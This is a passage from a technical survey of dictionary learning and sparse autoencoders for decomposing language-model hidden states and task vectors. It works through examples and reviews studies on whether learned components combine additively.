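In a small model, researchers know the true parts of the data. Before training, they can calculate what a sum or a tensor product of those parts should look like. They can then vary one condition, such as whether the parts are independent, and see how the representation changes. Such experiments can show that additive representations arise from ordinary training and identify conditions under which they do. They can also refute general claims, such as that every task has a fixed task vector.

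Nobody has a list of the true parts for a large model. Natural text also mixes independent, correlated and strictly dependent features, while each small model has mostly one kind. Shai and colleagues argue that large models should be under more pressure to split the world into parts, because the size of a joint representation grows exponentially with the number of parts. But this pressure favours additivity only where the parts are close to independent. The results of Prieto and colleagues suggest that a shortage of space pushes a model towards shared directions when parts often occur together.

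The transformers of Shai and colleagues always tracked all five processes, and those of Yan and colleagues inferred one task at a time. Neither team trained a small model to judge colour alone, size alone or both together, depending on the prompt. Training such a model on most pairs of attributes and testing it on the rest would show whether the remainder stays small for held-out pairs, and whether the composed vector works where the model itself succeeds.

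## Splitting token embeddings into components learned from data

Researchers can use dictionary learning to try to learn a large model's components from its hidden states. The method searches for a set of directions (the dictionary) such that every hidden state is approximately a sum of a few of them. Researchers work out what each direction stands for afterwards, from the tokens in which it is strongest, rather than choosing the concepts beforehand. This could avoid a problem with adding task vectors, where a person may divide a task into different subtasks than the model does.

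### How dictionary learning works

For a hidden state x, the approximation is

x ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₘdₘ

where d₁ to dₘ are the directions, or components, and the weights α₁ to αₘ say how strongly each is present. The dictionary usually has more components than the space has dimensions, to allow for feature superposition. Many sets of weights can then produce the same vector, so the method needs a reason to prefer one of them. It looks for the directions and weights that minimise

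½ ‖x − Σ αᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

summed over all the hidden states in the data. No weight may be negative, and no direction may be longer than 1.

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, which measures how much of x the sum leaves out. The other term, the sparsity penalty, adds λ for every unit of weight, so a component gets a weight above zero only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. Without the limit on length, the method could double the length of every direction and halve every weight, which would halve the penalty without changing the sum.

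Weights that cannot be negative are easier to interpret because each component is either absent or present to some degree. For example, "cold" cannot be represented as a weight of −2 for "hot". *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses the method to find texts on which two language models perform differently, and it restricts the weights in this way on the grounds that its features should be additive.

Training alternates between finding the best weights for a batch of hidden states with the directions fixed and adjusting the directions with those weights fixed. Each step is a convex problem, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a suboptimal solution within a step. Optimizing the weights and directions together is not convex, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries.

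To interpret a component, researchers run the trained dictionary over many texts and list the tokens with the largest weights for that component. If the top tokens are "hospital", "nurse" and "clinic", they might name it "medical". The name describes only the strongest cases, and the component may also be weakly active in different kinds of text.

### A worked example with three components

Suppose the hidden state of "red" in the prompt "large red →" is (3, 3, 4, 0.2). The dictionary has four perpendicular unit vectors, one along each coordinate, which represent the word "red", the colour task, the size task and the letter-counting task, in that order.

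When the directions are perpendicular, the method can choose each weight separately. If c is the entry for a component, its weight α minimises ½(c − α)² + λα. The minimum is at α = c − λ, or at zero if c is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.5, the result is

x ≈ 2.5 × red + 2.5 × colour + 3.5 × size

The penalty has removed the letter-counting component, which was probably noise, and made the other three weights too small by 0.5 each. The objective is about 4.65, with 0.40 from the error and 4.25 from the penalty. The exact weights would give no error but a penalty of 5.1.

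We now add a fifth direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), for colour and size together. The part of x that belongs to the two tasks, (3, 4), lies along this direction and has length 5. The best solution now gives a weight of 2.5 to "red", 4.5 to the combined component, and zero to the separate colour and size components. The objective falls to 0.27 + 3.50 = 3.77.

This happens even though the state is an exact sum of a colour effect and a size effect. Separate components of strength 3 and 4 need a total weight of 7 before shrinkage, while a single combined component needs only 5. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined component over the separate ones, even though the additive claim describes the separate ones. Whether a real dictionary learns a combined component depends on how often the parts occur together and how many components the dictionary can hold. Anders and colleagues reported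 such "composed features" in small toy models in 2024. Finding a "colour and size" component in a dictionary is therefore not evidence against additivity.

### From word vectors to contextual embeddings

Researchers first applied the method to static word vectors, which are the same in every context. In 2018, Arora and colleagues split each vector into a limited number of components, which they called discourse atoms. In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues let the number of components vary from word to word, because some words have more senses than others. They worked mainly with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors.

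Zhang and colleagues found that the vector for "apple" consists mainly of factors for technology, fruit, desserts and living things. The vector for "China" contains factors for countries, Chinese place names and pottery, because the training text did not distinguish "China" from "china". They could not identify a clear meaning for somewhat less than 10% of the factors.

They also added factors to word vectors and looked for the nearest word. Adding four times the "female" factor to "king" gave "queen", and adding four times the "vehicle" factor to "hospital" gave "ambulance". Adding the factor for negative prefixes to "unwise" gave "prudent", which is harder to explain because subtracting the factor would have been the natural operation. These tests show that the factors capture relations among word vectors, but the tests didn't include a language model that could use the factors.

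Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* that contextual embeddings are also sparse sums of components, which they called transformer factors. They trained one dictionary on the 768-entry hidden states from all of BERT's layers, which let them follow a single factor through the model. For each layer, they averaged the factor's 1,000 largest weights and looked for the layer where this average was highest.

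Factors that peaked in the early layers usually corresponded to one sense of a word. In layer 0, one factor was active for "left" in all its senses. By layer 4, its strongest activations were all on the verb, as in "he left his family". Yun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the verb from this factor's weight alone, with an F1 score of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech reached 96.3%, so one component had captured practically all of this distinction.

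Factors that peaked after layer 6 corresponded to patterns in phrases and sentences. For some of these factors, Yun and colleagues counted how many of the 200 strongest cases fitted the factor's pattern.

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something unfortunate happens | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several nouns in a row, as in a list | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
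| An institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| A measurement followed by its conversion | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |

The names given to factors are not always exact. Yun and colleagues described one factor as a detector of consecutive adjectives and tested it on altered versions of a sentence about an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". The factor's weight was 9.5 for the original sentence. Replacing most of the adjectives with neutral ones such as "smooth" and "electronic" lowered the weight to 6.2, even though the list of adjectives remained. Deleting three adjectives lowered it only to 7.8. The factor therefore seems to respond to emotive or evaluative language as well as to the grammatical pattern.

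In the highest layers, Yun and colleagues found factors that depend on long stretches of text. One was active when a passage repeated itself, whatever the repeated words were. Another was active at the beginning of a biography. They masked random words, fitted a linear model to the resulting changes in the biography factor's weight, and found that the person's name, date of birth, family relations and career all contributed.

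The biography factor matters for the additive claim because it gives a combination of simpler components its own component. If BERT itself has such a direction, that direction belongs to the remainder r. But the dictionary could also have merged parts that BERT represents separately, as the worked example shows.

### How sparse autoencoders scaled up the method

Yun and colleagues solved a separate optimisation problem for every hidden state, with up to 1,000 iterations each. A sparse autoencoder replaces this with a small neural network that estimates all the weights in one step:

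α = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dα + b′

The encoder, W and b, computes the weights, which ReLU keeps non-negative. The decoder, D and b′, adds up the components, which researchers usually call features. Training adjusts both together, usually to minimize the reconstruction error plus the same sparsity penalty. Some later versions, such as JumpReLU and TopK, reduce the shrinkage seen in the worked example. JumpReLU leaves a weight unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest weights.

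The gain in speed made larger dictionaries and models practical. Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023, and Templeton and colleagues applied them to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Yun and colleagues had needed about two days on one graphics card to process 200,000 batches of 200 vectors, or 40 million vectors. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (2025), Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues trained each autoencoder on about 150 million tokens in three hours, on more powerful hardware. They also used public dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for Gemma 2 models.

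### Splitting sentences through their tokens

Many sentence embeddings are averages of token embeddings. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, used this to trace a sentence's vector back to components of its tokens. If each token is a sum of components, the average is a sum of the same components with averaged weights:

s = Σ ᾱₖdₖ

where ᾱₖ is the average weight of component k over the sentence. They measured the contribution of each component as ᾱₖ(dₖ · s). If the reconstruction is exact, these contributions add up to s · s, the squared length of the sentence vector.

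The method set some of the linguistic categories in advance, by requiring the weights to predict each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to other words as well as reconstruct the tokens. The experiments used three embedding models and 20,000 sentences from the Brown corpus, a labelled collection of American English. In the most closely studied dictionary, which had only 64 components, one component was active mainly for adjectives that modify a noun, and another for numbers. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most to the sentence vectors.

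Lower reconstruction error did not always come with more interpretable components. In the experiments on MiniLM, a small sentence model, the run with the lowest mean squared error (0.034) had an F1 score of 0.78 for parts of speech, while the run with the highest F1 score (0.87) had an error of 0.080. MPNet, another of the models, had much lower errors (0.007 to 0.017), but its best F1 score was only 0.71. Errors are hard to compare across models because they depend on the scale of each model's vectors.

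The study shows that a small dictionary can preserve much grammatical information. Like the averaged embeddings of Guo and colleagues, this result is not evidence that the model itself composes meaning by addition, because any dictionary that reconstructs the tokens will reconstruct their average at least as well.

### "Atoms" with almost perfect reconstruction

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) aims to define the basic units of a model's hidden states, which it calls atoms. A set of directions qualifies as atoms if the directions are nearly perpendicular and every hidden state is a sum of a few of them with non-negative weights. These atoms are unrelated to atomic subtasks.

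They evaluate such units with two numbers. R² is the share of the variation in the hidden states that the units explain. They define stability as the share of units that remain distinguishable from each other when several are active, a criterion they derive from compressed sensing. It does not measure whether a second training run would find the same units.

| Unit | R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
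| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Features from existing sparse autoencoders | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Atoms | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The figures for atoms come from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Hu and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders to find the atoms, and conclude that the usual features fall short because the dictionaries are too small for the amount of data.

A high R² proves little on its own. Neurons reconstruct every embedding perfectly, simply because any vector is the sum of its own entries. Even an R² of 99.9% leaves 0.1% of the variation unexplained, and a dictionary with that score could completely miss the difference between judging colour and judging size if that difference accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation.

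The requirement of perpendicular directions is also weaker than it sounds, because Hu and colleagues measure angles with an inner product that they construct from the atoms themselves. If the columns of D are the atoms, the inner product of u and v is

uᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹v

The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart by the usual measure. If they are the atoms, their inner product under (DDᵀ)⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2] is zero, so they count as perpendicular. The same is true of any set with as many independent vectors as dimensions. Hu and colleagues use larger sets, whose members cannot all be perpendicular, and allow small overlaps. They defend this inner product on the grounds that ordinary angles depend on the coordinates, and Yao and colleagues argue much the same. But because any basis is perpendicular under the inner product built from it, this test cannot show which basis is right.

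Hu and colleagues find that the dictionary has to grow with the amount of data, which they call intuitive because more data contain more atoms. Larger collections of text do contain more concepts, but a dictionary could also grow by storing individual hidden states. With one component for every hidden state in the data, it would reconstruct each state perfectly from a single component and reveal nothing about the model. Results on new text can distinguish these cases, especially when the text combines concepts in ways the training data did not.

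### Task vectors as sums of features

Kharlapenko and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to task vectors, so their work bears more directly on the additive claim. They made a task vector for each of 23 tasks by averaging the hidden states of the arrows in prompts with examples. Most experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B.

Passing a task vector through the autoencoder worked poorly. It activated more than ten features on average, mostly unrelated to the task, and the reconstructed vector was clearly less effective than the original when injected. One reason is that the autoencoder had learned from individual hidden states, while a task vector is an average of many. Solving for the best weights without the encoder did not help much.

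They then developed a method called task vector cleaning. It starts from the autoencoder's weights θ, injects the resulting sum of features into prompts without examples, and adjusts the weights to minimise

L(θ) + λ Σ |θᵢ|

where L(θ) is low when the model gives the correct answers a high probability. This removed 50 to 80% of the active features across several models while preserving the vector's effect, and it often improved the effect.

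Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that a sparse sum of features approximates task vectors well. The sum approximates a vector's effect rather than the vector itself, because the objective does not require the two to be close. A sum that works better than the original vector must differ from it. The result shows that the later layers can use a sum of a few features to do a task, but it does not show that the model's state consists of those features.

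Other experiments connect the features more closely to the model's normal processing. The features that survive cleaning are active in ordinary text just before the model completes a task. In "hot and cold", for example, the antonym feature is active on "and". In prompts with examples, about 90% of these features' activation falls on the arrows. Another group of features is active on the answers in the examples, where the model can detect which task they demonstrate. Removing these detection features usually made the features that carry out the corresponding tasks much weaker.

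Most features improved only one task when injected alone. The main exception resembles the composition of subtasks. According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, tasks that translate into English share a general translation feature and need an additional feature for the language. In simplified form,

v(French to English) ≈ translation + French

v(Spanish to English) ≈ translation + Spanish

If this holds exactly, replacing the French feature with the Spanish one should turn one task vector into the other. The evidence comes from inspecting the strongest features, and "French" by itself is not a task a model could do.

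None of the 23 tasks combines two others on the list, so the study does not show whether the features of a complex task match those of its subtasks. A direct test would decompose the vectors for finding antonyms, for capitalising, and for doing both. If the complex vector is a sum, its features should be those of the two subtasks, with similar weights after subtracting a baseline.

Thresholds complicate this comparison. Suppose an autoencoder ignores every weight below 0.5, and a feature scores 0.3 for each of the two subtasks. The feature is missing from both subtasks' lists, but it scores 0.6 in the exact sum of their vectors and so looks new. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes a controlled test for such problems. The artificial hidden states are exact sums of 10, 50 or 100 known directions in 50 dimensions, with each direction active 20% of the time. Because these vectors are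 additive, any failure of the learned features to combine predictably must come from the autoencoder or from crowding. Ten directions can fit in 50 dimensions without crowding.

How much tasks overlap in the features they use can also depend on the type of autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compared the features that matter for four in-context tasks, measuring overlap as the number of features shared by two tasks divided by the number that matter for either. With ReLU autoencoders, no pair of tasks scored above 0.13. The overlap was greater with two types that keep only the largest weights. The study suggests that the shared features support in-context learning in general, while the others reflect the particular task. This resembles the split into a baseline b and the effects of subtasks, but the type of autoencoder affects which features count as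 shared.

The short lists of features also leave out much of what the model does. When Kharlapenko and colleagues kept only the 500 most important features in layers 10 to 17, counting the same feature separately at each type of token, the model retained an average of about 60% of its performance on a task. Between 10 and 60 features were enough to reach the same level when they restricted the test to layers 11 and 12.

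### Are the components the model's own?

A dictionary can reconstruct hidden states well without containing the units that the model uses. One reason is that there is no single correct level of detail. Hu and colleagues point out that a feature can split into several narrower ones or merge with others when the settings change. *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (2025) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. A larger dictionary might have separate features for judging the colour of cubes and of spheres, while a smaller one has a single feature for judging colour. The number of components in a complex task then depends partly on the researcher's settings, unlike the remainder r, which researchers can calculate directly from four hidden states.

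Interpretable components are not enough either, because an untrained model might yield them too. Guo and colleagues found that even an untrained BERT's embeddings reflected which words a sentence contained. A dictionary trained on such a network could find a component that responds to "hospital" and "nurse" if those words tend to occur together. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of dictionary on a copy of the model with random weights. Only what the trained model adds to this baseline can be a result of its training.

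Sparse autoencoders can also be compared with simple linear probes. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, cite earlier work for the view that sparse autoencoders "can often underperform linear baselines". They make this remark in passing, in a study that proposes a different way to control models. Still, it would not be surprising if a probe detected a known concept better, since it is trained on labels for exactly that concept.

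Supporters of dictionary learning can reply that its purpose is to find structure that nobody has labelled. Yun and colleagues argued in 2021 that a probe can only confirm structure researchers already have in mind. In BERT, for example, they found a factor for measurements with conversions, which they had not expected. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of sparse autoencoders remains unclear, but offer their detection features as evidence that the method can discover parts of a mechanism. Hu and colleagues attribute poor reconstruction to dictionaries that are too small, rather than to the approach itself. Discovering new components is a good reason to use the method, but researchers still need to test whether the model uses each one.

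Even components that pass this test individually may not have additive effects. An autoencoder's decoder always adds its features, but the later layers can make two features strengthen or weaken each other. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes to measure this by keeping or removing different subsets of features while leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged. For two features, the interaction in the model's response f is

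f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

This interaction has the same form as the remainder r but concerns the output instead of the hidden state. Its value can depend on how researchers measure the response. Suppose a model is asked whether an object is both red and large, and has one feature for each property. Its preference for "yes", measured as the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", is −3 with neither feature, −1 with either one alone and 1 with both. The model correctly prefers "yes" only when both features are present. The interaction is zero, so the features have additive effects on the logit difference. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the corresponding probabilities of "yes" are 0.05, 0.27 and 0.73. Measured this way, the interaction is 0.24, so the effects are not additive.
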